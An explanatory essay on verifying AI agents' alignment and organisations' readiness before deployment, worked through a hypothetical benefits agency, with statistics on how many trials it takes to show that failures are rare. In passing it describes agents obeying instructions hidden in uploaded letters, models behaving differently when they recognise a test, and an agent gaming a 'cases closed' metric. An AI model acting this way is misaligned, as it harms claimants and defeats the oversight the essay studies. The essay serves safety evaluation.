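# Verifying alignment and testing institutional readiness before AI agents are deployed

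## Agents, alignment and the decision to deploy

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that takes actions through tools, over many steps, towards a task someone has given it. Businesses and public bodies are starting to use agents for work that staff used to do, such as drafting letters, dealing with customers and processing transactions. An organisation that wants to hand an agent real tools and real authority has two things to check beforehand: whether the agent will act as intended in that particular workplace, and whether the organisation can supervise the agent, correct it and stop it. Many organisations check less than this. Bousetouane (2026), in *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith*, complains that release decisions still rest on demonstrations, capability scores and behavioural tests, which cannot show that an agent is ready for live use. (His company, ProofAgent.ai, makes a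 tool for scoring readiness, so he has an interest in the complaint.)

A chatbot responds to a message with text, and a person decides what to do with that text. With an agent, software acts on the model's output in a loop. The software gives the model a task and a list of tools with descriptions, such as tools for searching a database, sending an email or changing a field. The model asks to use a tool, the software runs it and returns the result, and the model makes its next request. The loop continues until the task is complete or something stops it, such as a step limit or a person.

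A chatbot asked how to record a change of address returns instructions, which a clerk can read and reject if they are wrong, but an agent given the same job changes the address in the database itself. Bousetouane lists the new failures this makes possible. An agent may use the wrong tool, follow a malicious instruction, expose private information, break the organisation's policy or act outside the scope its owners approved. Mistakes in one step also carry into later steps, because the agent uses its earlier results as input.

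### How much agents can now do

In *Research acceleration*, published in November 2026, OpenAI estimates that its coding agents independently completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35% over the same period. OpenAI measured its own agents on its own internal work, and success rates varied widely by type of work: 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them, and 25% for writing code for the systems that run finished models.

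Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks, give much longer figures. The best known comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. Skilled professionals first attempt most of the tasks, and METR times them. Agents then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the time the humans needed. The 50% time horizon is the human completion time at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. This time indicates how hard a task is, not how long the agent takes, and an agent that succeeds usually finishes several times faster than the person did.

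*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Faisal took that figure from another news outlet, The Information, so it is secondhand at best.

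The writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such figures are badly misleading. He estimated that, on real tasks inside AI companies, agents could succeed 80% of the time at tasks about nine minutes long at Google and about 16 minutes long at OpenAI. He had already raised the OpenAI figure to allow for tasks that researchers had described ambiguously or that were impossible to solve. Estimates extrapolated from METR's benchmark were 33 times longer than the OpenAI figure and 41 times longer than the Google one.

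Much of this gap comes from differences between METR's tasks and office work, most of which METR itself points out. Its tasks are self-contained and come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, while office work draws on earlier conversations and unwritten knowledge, and often no algorithm can score the result. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks. They also did poorly on the work in its November update that calls for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) recounts that METR asked models to design new evaluations and that its staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

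For anyone considering using an agent, the pattern of its failures may matter more than its time horizon. METR found that GPT-5, a model from 2025, had a 50% horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it succeeded on every attempt at about a third, failed on every attempt at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Failures therefore cluster in particular kinds of task, and an agent with a good average can still fail every time on one kind of case.

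### Alignment

An agent's capability is what it can do, and its alignment is the degree to which it acts as its developer and legitimate users intend, including in situations they did not foresee. "Legitimate" excludes, for example, a fraudster who hides an instruction to the agent in an uploaded letter. Most of the difficulty lies in the unforeseen situations, because nobody can write down everything they want. Designers instead use something they can measure, and a system may score well on that measure without achieving its purpose. In one well-known case, designers trained a program to win a simulated boat race by giving it points for hitting targets along the course. The program earned more points by circling and repeatedly crashing into the same few targets than it would have by finishing the race. An agent whose owners rate it on cases closed per hour could fail similarly.

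An article for lawyers and compliance staff on the legal commentary site Mondaq compares verifying an agent's alignment to checking the character of someone before hiring them for a position of trust. It identifies three aspects of behaviour to check. "Goal fidelity" is whether the agent pursues its task by appropriate means. "Consistency under observation" is whether it behaves the same when there are signs of testing. "Boundary respect" is whether it does only what it should, even when its access would let it do more, such as send an email that nobody asked for.

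Deploying an agent is like hiring a person only up to a point. A person's good character mostly carries over between jobs, but an agent's conduct depends heavily on its deployment setting, that is, its tasks, data, tools, permissions, users and supervision. Bousetouane compared agents in healthcare and finance and found that the instructions and information given to an agent strongly affected its reliability. More capable models behaved better, but capability alone did not determine whether an agent was ready. A good record in one setting is therefore weak evidence of how an agent will behave in another, even when the model is the same.

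### Who decides what

A hypothetical benefits agency that pays income support wants an AI agent to read letters, forms and data from other offices and update claimants' records. The agent would make 2,000 record changes a day, every day of the year. A human would review 5% of them, or 100 a day, and the other 1,900 would take effect without review. The agency will tolerate at most one grave error a year, meaning a change that wrongly cuts off someone's payments.

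A year of this comes to 730,000 changes, so the agency is asking for no more than about 1.4 grave errors per million. The main obstacle is reliability rather than the length of task an agent can manage, since each change is short. An agent that avoided grave errors in 99% of its changes would still commit 7,300 a year, or 20 a day. METR does not report time horizons even at 99% success, because measuring them accurately would take many more tasks. An agent can also fail at a task without doing grave harm, for example by handing a confusing case back to a clerk. That is one reason why a general capability score, high or low, is a poor guide to the rate of grave errors.

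Several people and organisations affect whether that number holds. The developer is the organisation that trains the model or builds the agent. Often one company trains a general model and another writes the surrounding software and connects the tools. The agency is the deployer, the institution that uses the agent and is responsible for its use.

Someone then has to configure the agent. At the agency, a small project team, perhaps with a contractor, might write its instructions on which benefit rules apply, how much evidence justifies a change, and when to pass a case to a person. Whoever runs the records system grants permissions. The agent could be allowed only to read records, or also to correct addresses, change bank details or stop payments altogether, and each added permission makes a new kind of mistake possible. At this stage people set the agent's autonomy, meaning how much it may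 do without human approval, and they may do it in an afternoon by ticking boxes on an administrator's screen.

Supervision falls to the reviewer who sees the 100 cases, whoever watches the daily totals for anything odd, and whoever has the authority to switch the agent off. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that agents often need close supervision because work that looks complete can contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct. A reviewer who checks only that every box on the form has an entry will miss these mistakes.

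The claimant suffers most when an agent makes a mistake. Someone whose payments are wrongly stopped may miss the rent weeks before an appeal succeeds, despite having no part in choosing the model, writing the instructions or granting the permissions. The agency has to handle appeals and make repayments, while the developer may never hear of the case.

Like responsibility, the knowledge needed to assess an agent is split between the developer and the agency. The agency cannot see how the developer trained the model, and the developer has probably never read the agency's rules on savings or shared custody. Mondaq advises deployers to treat this as they would any purchase from an outside supplier, by asking which published standard of behaviour the model follows, whether outside evaluators have tested it, and whether anyone has published the results, including the unflattering ones. The answers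 help, but they describe the model in general, so the agency still has to learn how this agent behaves with the agency's records and permissions.

### One question about the agent, one about the institution

Alignment verification means gathering evidence that a particular agent, in a particular setting, meets a stated specification of intended behaviour. Institutional readiness means that the agency deploying the agent has the authority, staff, data, money, legal basis and procedures to run it and stop it. An agency could get an excellent result on either one and a terrible result on the other.

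Even if training makes an agent perfectly aligned, the institution deploying it still needs backups and a duty manager with the authority to switch it off. Suppose that one Friday evening the tax office sends such an agent a file with the wrong incomes in it. The agent applies the rules correctly to those figures and begins to stop payments. A clerk notices, but nobody on duty has the authority to switch the agent off before Monday, and it makes another 4,000 changes over the weekend. On Monday the staff discover that the system kept no copy of the old entries, so they have to rebuild the records by hand.

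In the reverse case, the agency has a duty manager, full backups and a conscientious reviewer, but the agent tends to treat a missing document as proof that a claim has lapsed. If this causes a grave error in one change out of every 10,000, there will be 73 such errors a year. If the reviewer checks a random 5% of changes and catches every bad one she sees, she will stop three or four of these errors and about 69 will get through. To reduce the total to one a year by review alone, she and her colleagues would have to check nearly 99% of all changes, or about 1,970 a day.

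Mondaq reaches the same view from a legal perspective. It argues that a well-aligned model without governance controls still carries risk, and that strong controls around a poorly aligned one are "fighting uphill". Bousetouane warns that an organisation can comply with its rules on paper while its real control is weak, and can document its controls thoroughly while the agent behaves unsafely.

The two questions overlap because the institution decides what the agent can do, and good controls reduce the demands on the agent without removing them. If the agency withholds permission to stop payments and has a clerk make those changes, even a badly aligned agent can no longer cut anyone off directly. This is often a wise choice, but it leaves the clerk doing the part of the work that mattered most, and a wrong income or address entered by the agent can still lead the clerk to stop a payment. The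 agency also has to know where this agent tends to go wrong before it can tell which permissions to withhold.

A third, separate question is whether a machine is self-directed, meaning that it sets or keeps goals of its own that conflict with or are separate from the goals people gave it. An agent with no goals of its own could still cause the agency to exceed its limit of one grave error a year, as the faulty tax file would in a weekend.

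## What a claim of verified alignment must say

Suppose the company selling an AI agent to the benefits agency says the agent is aligned. The agency cannot check this claim, because no result would clearly contradict it. If the agent wrongly stops a payment, the company can reply that every system makes occasional mistakes, or that the agency worded its instructions badly.

The agency can also change its account of what it intended. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) points out that people easily reconstruct an intention after the event. Unless they fix it beforehand, they can describe almost any harmful result as "unintended" and blame misalignment. Großmann compares this with negligence law, under which courts judge an action by what someone could have known at the time. Whether an agent causes harm doesn't establish whether it is aligned, because an aligned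 agent may do harm by accident and a misaligned one may run for months without doing any. The two sides therefore need to write down what would count as failure before the agent starts work, in enough detail that an independent auditor could decide from the logs whether the claim held.

### The parts of a checkable claim

The claim must identify the exact model version, instructions, tools and permissions, because a test result applies only to the combination that was tested. When a developer runs the model on its own servers and updates it under the same name, the name no longer identifies the version, so the agency needs a fixed version or at least notice of every update.

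The claim also needs a specification of intended behaviour, which for the agency is a rulebook covering which benefit rules apply, how much evidence justifies a change, and when the agent must pass a case to a clerk. "Human values" would not work as a specification because, as Großmann argues, they differ between people, conflict with one another and change over time. He accepts that people can specify narrow tasks explicitly, for instance by restricting an agent to a list of approved actions. The agency is better placed than most deployers because legislation already settles much of what the agent should do.

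A claim of verified alignment must also specify the setting. Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Institutional AI* that alignment no longer makes sense as a property of a model in isolation. They mainly discuss groups of agents, such as pricing agents that each pursue an assigned goal and end up colluding. The setting also matters for a single agent, in more ordinary ways. If a benefits agency tested its agent only on typed forms, nobody knows how it handles handwritten letters, and if the tax office starts sending its data in a new format, the old results may mean little.

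A misspelt street name matters far less than a stopped payment, so the agency could set a separate limit for each kind of failure. But whether it can deploy the agent depends on the limit for grave errors.

That limit, one grave error in 730,000 changes, or a year's work, could be an average or a maximum for any one year. If it is an average and errors occur independently, an agent exactly at the limit has about a 26% chance of committing two or more grave errors in a given year. To have a 95% chance of committing no more than one in a year, an agent would have to average about one in two million changes. The agency settles for the average, which is already hard to demonstrate.

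Confidence is separate from the error rate. If an agent's error rate is above the claimed limit, a test with 95% confidence will pass it at most 5% of the time. 95% confidence does not mean that 95% of the agent's changes are right. In *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, Browne and Bailey (2025) propose readiness criteria for military AI. They concede that complete assurance of alignment is arguably impossible, and suggest a threshold instead, such as extensive testing that shows no violation of certain constraints. Such a threshold must state the number of trials, because a million clean trials support a much lower limit on the error rate than a thousand do.

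Finally, the claim needs an expiry date. Browne and Bailey note that a system can be ready when it enters service and become unready later, because someone retrains it or its performance drifts.

Put together, the agency's claim might read:

> Agent 3.2 consists of model release 14, instruction file 27, four tools (search records, change an address, change an income, stop a payment) and the permissions in schedule C. It updates income-support records as edition 9 of the agency's rulebook requires. This claim covers the kinds of letters, forms and data transfers that the agency received last year, at up to 2,000 changes a day, with a reviewer checking a random 5%. A grave error is a change that stops payments to someone entitled to them under the rulebook. The agency is 95% confident that, before any human review, the agent makes on average no more than one grave error per 730,000 changes.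 The claim lapses after twelve months, or sooner if anyone alters the model, instructions, tools, permissions or rulebook, or if a new kind of document arrives.

An auditor could show this claim to be false by finding ten grave errors in the first month, since an agent within the limit would average at most one a year. Most of the claim is paperwork that the agency could finish in a week, but showing that failures are rare enough to meet the limit takes a very large number of trials.

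### A correct agent with a wrong specification

Verification checks whether the agent meets the specification, while validation checks whether the specification captures what people need. An agent can pass verification perfectly even if its specification fails validation.

Suppose edition 9 requires the agent to stop a claimant's payment for any calendar month in which the claimant receives more than £1,500 in wages. A cleaner earns £900 every four weeks, which averages £975 a month over a year. But she has 13 paydays a year, so in one month she is paid twice and receives £1,800. The agent reads and adds up her payslips correctly and stops her payment for that month, as edition 9 requires.

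This does not count as a grave error under the claim above. The reviewer works from the same edition of the rulebook and approves it. If 5,000 claimants are in the cleaner's position, the agent will stop about 5,000 payments a year, and its measured error rate will be zero. More testing will not help, because the testers also take their correct answers from the rulebook.

Somebody has to look outside the rulebook to find the fault. The agency could run the rule on last year's cases and see who loses money, show it to welfare advisers and claimants, or ask a lawyer whether the law was meant to use a monthly total. Großmann separates deciding what the target should be from finding out what people want and what an action will lead to. The cleaner's case involves both problems. The people who wrote the rule may not have foreseen that she would lose her payment, but once they know, some may still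 defend the rule as simple and equal for everyone.

The case also shows that meeting a specification differs from being aligned. An agent that noticed the two paydays and passed the case to a clerk would probably be doing what the agency wanted, yet a strict test against edition 9 would mark it wrong. The agency could add an instruction to refer any case where the result looks odd given the claimant's yearly income, but someone would have to define "odd", and verification would still only compare the agent with the written text.

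### Capability, reliability and security

An agent may wrongly stop a payment for reasons unrelated to alignment. If it cannot read faint handwriting, it lacks a capability. If it reads the same letter correctly only nine times out of ten, it is unreliable, meaning it does not consistently get the right result under the same conditions. If a fraudster has stolen an administrator's password and changed the agent's instructions, the agency has a security problem. The failure would most clearly be one of alignment if the agent could read the letter and apply the rule, but stopped the payment because its owners rate it on cases closed and a reminder would keep the case open.

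An agent can do well on one of these properties and badly on another. For example, an agent that always treats a missing document as proof that a claim has lapsed is consistent but badly aligned. Browne and Bailey therefore assess alignment separately from "justified confidence", their term for evidence that a system performs its function reliably and within acceptable risk. The properties can also overlap. If an agent obeys an instruction that a fraudster has hidden in a letter, both the agency's security and the agent's alignment have failed.

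The agency's claim counts grave errors whatever their cause. This suits claimants, who lose the same money either way, but it means that exceeding the limit does not by itself show misalignment. The agency has to sort the failures by cause, because a better scanner will not fix an agent that avoids sending reminders. A clean result does not prove alignment either, since a model that recognises a test may behave differently in use.

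### What formal verification can prove

Testers try some cases and hope the rest are similar. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a system has a given property in every case that a precise description of the system allows.

In model checking, software searches a description of all the system's possible states and the steps between them for a route to a forbidden state. If it finds one, it prints the route so the engineers can see what to fix. In theorem proving, people and software construct a logical proof that the program has a required property, and a computer checks each step. This usually takes more skilled labour, but the proof can cover infinitely many states, as in a records system with any number of claimants.

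Both techniques work well on simple agents that follow written rules, and on the rules that control what any agent may do. Suppose the records system allows or blocks an action based on five yes-or-no facts, such as whether a clerk has approved it and whether 28 days have passed since the last letter. With four possible actions, there are 128 combinations, and a computer can check them all at once to see whether any would let the agent stop a payment without a clerk's approval.

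Real permission rules involve more facts than this, so engineers use a solver, a program that looks for values that satisfy a set of logical conditions. They use it to search for a case that the rules would allow but the policy forbids. If the solver proves that no such case exists, the rules are sound in that respect. The approach predates today's agents. *Agenra* (2026), which presents a language for writing agents' permissions, cites 2018 work that used solvers on access policies at Amazon Web Services.

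Researchers now apply solvers to agents built on large language models. *ActGov* (2026) describes a system in which a language model drafts permission rules from tool descriptions and records of harmless tasks and successful attacks. A solver then looks for gaps and conflicts, and any counterexample sends the draft back for revision. Administrators approve the final rules. In *FAVA*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) run the solver while the agent works. Their software keeps a graph of where data came from and what depends on it, and the solver checks the graph against the policy before any action that would change something. If the check fails, the software blocks the action and reports why.

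Both systems still rely on a language model to turn ordinary language into something a solver can use. In *FAVA*, the model translates the user's task into constraints, and in *ActGov*, it sorts the context of an action into fixed categories. If the model files a letter about a lost job under "income has risen", the solver will approve the wrong change even though its logic is correct, because the proof covers only what the rules allow once the facts have been classified.

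Proving something about the language model itself is much harder. Großmann reports that checking even simple properties of a common type of neural network is NP-complete, which means that the running time of every known method grows extremely fast in the worst cases. For a simplified form of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, the worst cases need memory that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. He adds that these worst-case results do not show that every restricted system is hard to verify.

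Even with faster computers, a proof would need an exact statement of the property, and nobody can write a formula for "this letter reports a change of income". The agency can state precisely that no payment stops without a clerk's approval, but it cannot do the same for "no payment stops wrongly", because it would have to define the right answer for every letter anyone might send.

### What undecidability rules out

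Some authors go further and say that alignment is undecidable. This is true in a precise sense, but people often conclude more from the theorem than it proves.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, set out the argument that no checker can examine any given agent's code and always determine correctly whether the agent will ever misbehave. If such a checker existed, an engineer could build an agent that runs the checker on its own code, then misbehaves if it passes and behaves if it fails. The checker would be wrong either way. Rice's theorem (1953) extends this result to every property of what programs do, as long as some programs have the property and others lack it.

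*SoK* (2025), a survey of trust and permissions in agents, applies the same reasoning to a fixed set of permissions. Its proof uses an agent that ignores all outside instructions, runs an arbitrary program, and deletes the whole system if that program ever finishes. Determining whether this agent will break its permissions requires determining whether the program finishes, and Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can do that for all programs.

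These theorems rule out a single procedure that can check every possible program, always gives an answer and is always right. They do not rule out a checker that handles only a restricted class of programs, a checker that sometimes returns "don't know", or a proof that a particular program is safe. Melo and colleagues conclude that developers should build systems from parts they have already proved, rather than try to verify an arbitrary system afterwards.

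A neural network of fixed size is decidable because it always finishes and accepts a finite number of inputs. If its input is L bits long, one could in principle check all 2^L possibilities. For a one-page letter of 2,000 characters, stored at eight bits each, that number has more than 4,800 digits, so the method is useless in practice. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, explains that putting the network in an agent's loop removes the guarantee that it finishes, because the loop may never end. Limiting the number of steps restores the guarantee, though the checking may still take far too long.

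Melo and colleagues also describe a less demanding method. A filter inspects each output before it takes effect and replaces any unacceptable one with a harmless default. The system then meets the filter's standard however the model behaves. The agency could use such a filter to send a clerk every unapproved request to stop a payment. If the records system refuses all requests to delete the database, the agency does not have to predict whether the agent will ever make one, which is the question in the *SoK* proof. But a filter that caught every wrongful stop would have to determine the right answer in each case, and an agency with such a filter would have little need for the agent.

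Systems that change over time are harder to verify. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, agrees that one fixed, finite system can be checked in principle, though doing so is often impractical. But he argues that no algorithm can decide in general whether a self-rewriting system that is safe now will still be safe after its next change. He concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped evolving can be certified permanently. The paper is a single-author preprint about a very general class of systems, and its result does not rule out checking a particular update, but it does support the expiry clause in the agency's claim. Even an agent that cannot change its own code may keep notes that alter how it handles later cases. The agency should either forbid such notes or treat them as part of the instructions,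 so that a change to them ends the claim.

### When a short test is enough

Under some conditions a few questions can certify an agent completely. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, looked for the equivalent of a driving test that a person could give to any robot. In their setup a robot moves between states, and the human has a reward function that scores each state. The robot is aligned to within a tolerance ε if, for every state s,

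best(s) − robot(s) ≤ ε

Here best(s) is the highest total reward, as the human judges it, that any behaviour could be expected to earn starting from s, and robot(s) is the total that the robot's own behaviour would be expected to earn. Both totals count later rewards for less than earlier ones. If ε is zero, the robot is exactly aligned, and the human could not improve on its choices anywhere.

One of their examples is a small island on a grid. Reaching the green exit earns 50 points, each white square loses 1 and each blue water square loses 50. Two questions are enough to test any robot that meets their assumptions. In one, the robot chooses between a route to the exit and a route that wanders over more white squares. In the other, it chooses between a route over white squares and one through water.

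This works because the robot's score for a route is a weighted sum of the features along it, here the colours of the squares. If w stands for the robot's weights, preferring the good route to the bad one means that

w · (good − bad) > 0

where "good" and "bad" are the feature totals for the two routes. Each answer therefore rules out part of the space of possible weights. Brown and colleagues choose questions so that, for all the weights that remain, whatever is best by the robot's scoring is also best by the human's. The tester never has to watch the robot on the other squares.

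The proof rests on strong assumptions. The robot must be rational, meaning that it always picks the actions that maximise some reward function. This lets the tester infer from a few answers how it will act everywhere. The robot and the human must also score the world using the same features, and the human's reward function must be known. The tester also needs access to the robot's weights, its scores or its preferences between routes, since seeing its actions is not enough.

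A still more powerful tester can design the test environments herself and see the robot's entire optimal behaviour in each. Two environments are then enough for her to verify alignment, within a tolerance, across infinitely many others that share the same states and rewards.

Brown and colleagues also tried a version in a driving simulator. Nobody had written down the reward function, so they had to build the test from a human's preferences. With a simulated human, the best tests classified every robot correctly, and one of them needed only six questions, selected from 100 the simulated human had answered. In a small pilot with real people's preferences, accuracy was 72%. That is far too low for a safety certificate, though a small pilot is weak evidence of how good such tests could become.

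They also prove that if the tester can only observe what an agent does, no finite number of observations can certify exact alignment. This negative result matters more to the agency. Suppose each question has four possible actions, one of them right. An agent that acts at random has about a one-in-a-million chance of getting ten in a row right. More questions shrink that chance, but it never reaches zero.

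A large language model does not clearly meet the assumptions behind the short test. Pierucci and colleagues cite research in which models' stated preferences were fairly coherent, and more so in larger models, which is some evidence that they act as if they had a reward function. But the proof requires every action to follow from that function, and coherent survey answers do not show that it does. Also, no one has a list of the features that the agency and the model both use to judge a letter about lost wages. The agency could ask the agent which of two decisions it prefers, but would then have to show that the answers match what the agent does with real records. In practice the agency can only observe the agent's actions, so it must state an error rate and a confidence level rather than claim the certainty of a proof.

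## How many trials it takes to show that failures are rare

The agency wants 95% confidence that its agent averages no more than one grave error per 730,000 changes. The simplest test is to run the agent on many cases and accept it only if it makes no grave errors.

Suppose the agent makes a grave error with probability p on each case, independently of the other cases. It gets through one case cleanly with probability 1 − p, and through n cases with probability (1 − p)^n. For an agent at the limit, this last chance must be no more than a, which is 0.05 for 95% confidence:

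(1 − p)^n ≤ a

Solving for n gives

n ≥ ln(a) / ln(1 − p)

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, and ln(0.05) is about −3, so n is about 3/p. The agency's p is one in 730,000, so the agency needs about 2.2 million trials without a grave error, which is three years of the agent's work. One year without a grave error would support only a limit of three a year.

One grave error during the test does not prove that the agent is over the limit, but it does mean that the agency needs more trials. If the test allows one failure, the chance of passing is the chance of no failures plus the chance of exactly one:

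(1 − p)^n + np(1 − p)^(n − 1) ≤ 0.05

This gives an n of about 4.7/p, or 3.5 million trials.

| Grave errors allowed in the test | Trials needed at 95% confidence | Years of the agency's work |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.2 million | 3.0 |
| 1 | 3.5 million | 4.7 |
| 2 | 4.6 million | 6.3 |
| 3 | 5.7 million | 7.8 |

The agency has to choose a row before it starts testing. If it plans for no failures but extends the test when one occurs, an agent whose failure rate is exactly at the limit passes about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

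An agent that makes grave errors at only half the permitted rate would still fail the zero-failure test 78% of the time. Allowing three failures raises its chance of passing from 22% to 46%, but the test then needs nearly eight years' worth of cases.

### Aircraft software and self-driving cars

Engineers who build safety-critical software ran into this problem decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a system with at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for an average of at least ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before it failed. Testers running 10,000 copies at once could still expect to wait at least 114 years to see a single failure.

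They also examined a popular shortcut, which is to fix each bug as it is found, plot the falling failure rate and extend the trend. For one experimental program, the trend implied that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs and would need 340,000 years to find the last one. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why progress slows. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, so the remaining ones take longer to find, and fixing each one helps less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults caused an error only about once every 5,000 years of running.

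The agency can show that failures are rare much more easily than an aircraft maker can. Flight software may process ten inputs a second, and its permitted failure rate per input is about 500 million times lower than the agency's. Butler and Finelli also note that testers can run a slow system faster than it runs in service. If each case takes a minute, 100 copies of the agent could process 2.2 million stored cases in about 15 days.

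Someone must also decide whether each answer is right. At five minutes a case, that would take about 180,000 hours, or a year's work for more than 100 clerks. The agency could save most of this labour by comparing the agent's changes with the changes clerks made at the time and reviewing only the cases where they differ. But it would then miss every case in which the agent and the clerk made the same mistake.

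Self-driving cars raise the same problem. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, starts from the American rate of 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour. A test with an 80% chance of detecting a 20% improvement over human drivers would require about 11 billion miles, which would take the same fleet 500 years. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test-driving alone cannot establish safety before the cars go on sale.

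Ten years later, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, came close to the smaller of these distances. It had covered 220 million miles by March 2026, according to *Waymo achieves 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than humans over 220 million miles* (Alvarez, 2026). Reductions in more common accidents can be shown with far fewer miles. In Atlanta, Waymo reports statistically significant reductions in injury crashes and airbag crashes after 5.4 million miles. All these figures are the company's own, and it collected the miles by running cars without drivers on public roads, a step that a safety test was supposed to justify beforehand.

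Even a long clean record says less about the future than "95% confidence" may suggest. Littlewood and Strigini calculate what an observer should expect if she starts with no opinion about the failure rate. After a clean period of length T, her probability of seeing a further clean period of length t is

T / (T + t)

After three years' worth of trials without a grave error, the agency would have a 75% chance of getting through its first year without one, and an even chance of getting through the first three. Littlewood and Strigini admit that nobody starts from the complete ignorance these figures assume. But they show that when the test is short, the conclusion depends heavily on prior belief. An observer who concludes after 1,000 failure-free hours that a program has an even chance of running a million hours without failure must have believed that, or very nearly that, before the test began.

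### Why agents need more evidence than the formula implies

The formula assumes that trials are independent, that the test has the same mix of cases as real use, that the system doesn't change, and that somebody notices every failure. All four assumptions are doubtful for an AI agent.

Trials are not independent when the same flaw affects many cases. Suppose that letters come in standard formats, that each format arrives about 100 times, and that the agent handles a format correctly either every time or never. The 2.2 million clean trials then cover only about 22,000 formats, so the agency can claim only that no more than one format in 7,300 is bad. If 7,300 new formats arrive next year, one could be bad without exceeding that limit, and it would cause 100 grave errors. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on some tasks and always failed on others, which suggests that such clustering is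 realistic.

Running more copies of the agent gets through the cases sooner, but every copy has the same flaws, so in use 100 copies can all misread a new form on the same morning. Adding a second agent from another developer may also help less than hoped. If each agent makes a grave error in one case out of 1,000, both will do so in one case out of a million only if their errors are independent. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programmers wrote 27 versions of one program, and the experimenters ran each version on a million inputs. Versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini give one reason, which is that some inputs are harder than others, so an input that makes one version fail is more likely to make another fail.

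Errors can also be linked within a long task. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) points out that an agent may misunderstand an instruction in its first step and carry the mistake through the rest of a run, which can exceed 40 steps. An agent that processes 200 letters in one session could apply the same misunderstanding to all of them. The agency would then have to count each session as one trial, and three years of work would give it about 11,000 trials instead of 2.2 million.

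The mix of cases also changes, and Littlewood and Strigini stress that nobody knows how to convert a reliability figure for one environment into a figure for another. The agency would receive many more letters about lost jobs in a recession, and fraudsters would send more of whatever had worked before. The agency also can't easily tell whether its tests cover enough kinds of case. Huo and colleagues report that no measure of such coverage is widely accepted for agents. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, and running more trials would not correct for that.

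Model updates cause the most trouble for a test that takes years. An update meant to fix one fault may introduce another, and Littlewood and Strigini argue that the only way to gain confidence in the fix seems to be a long run without a failure arising from it. If the developer replaced the agency's model every six months, each version would handle 365,000 changes before the count had to start again. Even a record with no grave errors would then support a limit no lower than about six a year.

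After changing one part of a system, engineers sometimes reuse old evidence by showing that the rest still works as before. Littlewood and Strigini accept this only where the interactions between parts are simple and well understood. Retraining can alter weights throughout a language model, so the agency cannot isolate the part that changed. It can still run the old and new versions on the same stored letters and have clerks read every letter on which the two disagree. This would catch new errors on old kinds of letter, but a developer who sees the results may tune the next version to those letters, making them less useful for each later test.

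The fewer failures the agency detects, the more clean trials it needs. If it detects only half of all grave errors, it needs twice as many trials, or about 4.4 million. If it relies only on the reviewer who reads a random 5% of changes, she will need 60 years to check 2.2 million changes, even if she never misses an error. Claimants will report some wrongly stopped payments themselves, but others may assume the decision was right. An ordinary program often crashes when something goes wrong, but Huo and colleagues warn that an agent can fail silently and still produce a finished result.

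### Searching for failures

Testers can look for failures deliberately, for example by giving the agent contradictory payslips, half-legible dates or letters with hidden instructions, and using software to vary the inputs that come closest to causing an error. This can reveal a fault in an afternoon that random cases might not expose for years, and a single wrongful stop may justify changing the agent.

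A search for failures does not provide an error rate. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that it can turn up failures too rare ever to occur in use, and can miss common ones if the testers look in the wrong place. Passing a hard test also does not guarantee good performance on easier cases. An agent that copes with the strangest letter the testers can invent may still misread an ordinary one. Engineers can infer that a bridge that holds an unusually heavy load will carry lighter ones, but Littlewood and Strigini explain that software tends to fail on particular combinations of events rather than under too much of some measurable stress.

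### Forecasting from the worst cases

Jones and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, developed a way to estimate the risk of failures that a small test has not produced. A language model can respond differently each time it receives the same query, so a query that looks harmless after one try may cause bad behaviour once in 1,000 tries. They call the chance that a query causes bad behaviour its elicitation probability, here q. They measure q by sampling many responses or, where possible, by calculating it from the probabilities the model assigns to words.

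They then convert each q to a score:

score = −ln(−ln q)

In theory, and often in Jones and colleagues' data, the score that one query in n reaches or exceeds rises linearly with ln n. In a test of 1,000 queries, the tenth-highest score marks roughly the top 1%, and the highest marks the top 0.1%. The researchers fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to, say, the top 0.001% to estimate the score of the worst query among 100,000.

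They tried this on Claude models from 2024, with queries asking for help making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the highest q among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and it was too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a standard curve to all the queries rather than just the worst, forecast too low a value 72% of the time.

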